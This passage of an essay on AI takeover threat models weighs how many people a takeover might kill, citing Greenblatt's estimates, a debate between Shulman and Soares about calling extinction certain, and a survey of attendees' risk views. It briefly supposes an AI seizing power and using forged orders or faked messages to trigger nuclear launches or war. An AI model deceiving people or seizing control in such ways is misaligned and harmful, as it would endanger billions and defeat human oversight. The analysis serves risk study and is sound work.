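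The difference is largest for the measures Greenblatt mentions that would save lives without preventing a takeover. These might include better defences against engineered diseases, or nuclear launch systems that an AI couldn't trigger with forged orders. One commenter on his notes was particularly worried that an AI would use faked messages to start a nuclear war.

On Greenblatt's figures, the struggle for power kills about a quarter of humanity in the 85% of takeovers where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. If the risk of takeover is 10%, a measure that halved those deaths would save about 85 million lives in expectation. That is slightly more than would be saved by cutting the risk of takeover from 10% to 8%, although the measure would do nothing to keep humans in control. If there were only a 10% chance that the AI had any motive to spare people, the same measure would save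 about 10 million lives, because most survivors of the takeover would die soon afterwards.

### What people should say in public

Public claims require a more accurate estimate than most of these decisions do. In the 2023 comments, Shulman argued that if death is not nearly certain, telling people that it is would be "deceptive rhetoric". It could frighten people who care mainly about their families' lives into supporting a cause that its advocates value for other reasons. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

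Soares rejected the charge because he thought humanity's likely futures after a takeover involved something he would call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman's point still applies to anyone who repeats the claim without examining it, or who privately expects many people to survive.

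The claim can also give people a false idea of what researchers think. One commenter on the same post had believed that nearly everyone in the field put the chance of extinction above 90% if an unaligned AI took over, and was surprised to learn otherwise. The Harvard survey suggests that newcomers are the most easily persuaded. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk after the event and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The survey question combined extinction with disempowerment, so it's unclear which of the two the newcomers had come to fear.

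Christiano, Greenblatt and Levin agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people. Whether it would certainly kill everyone is disputed, and a speaker who says it would should tell the audience about the dispute.
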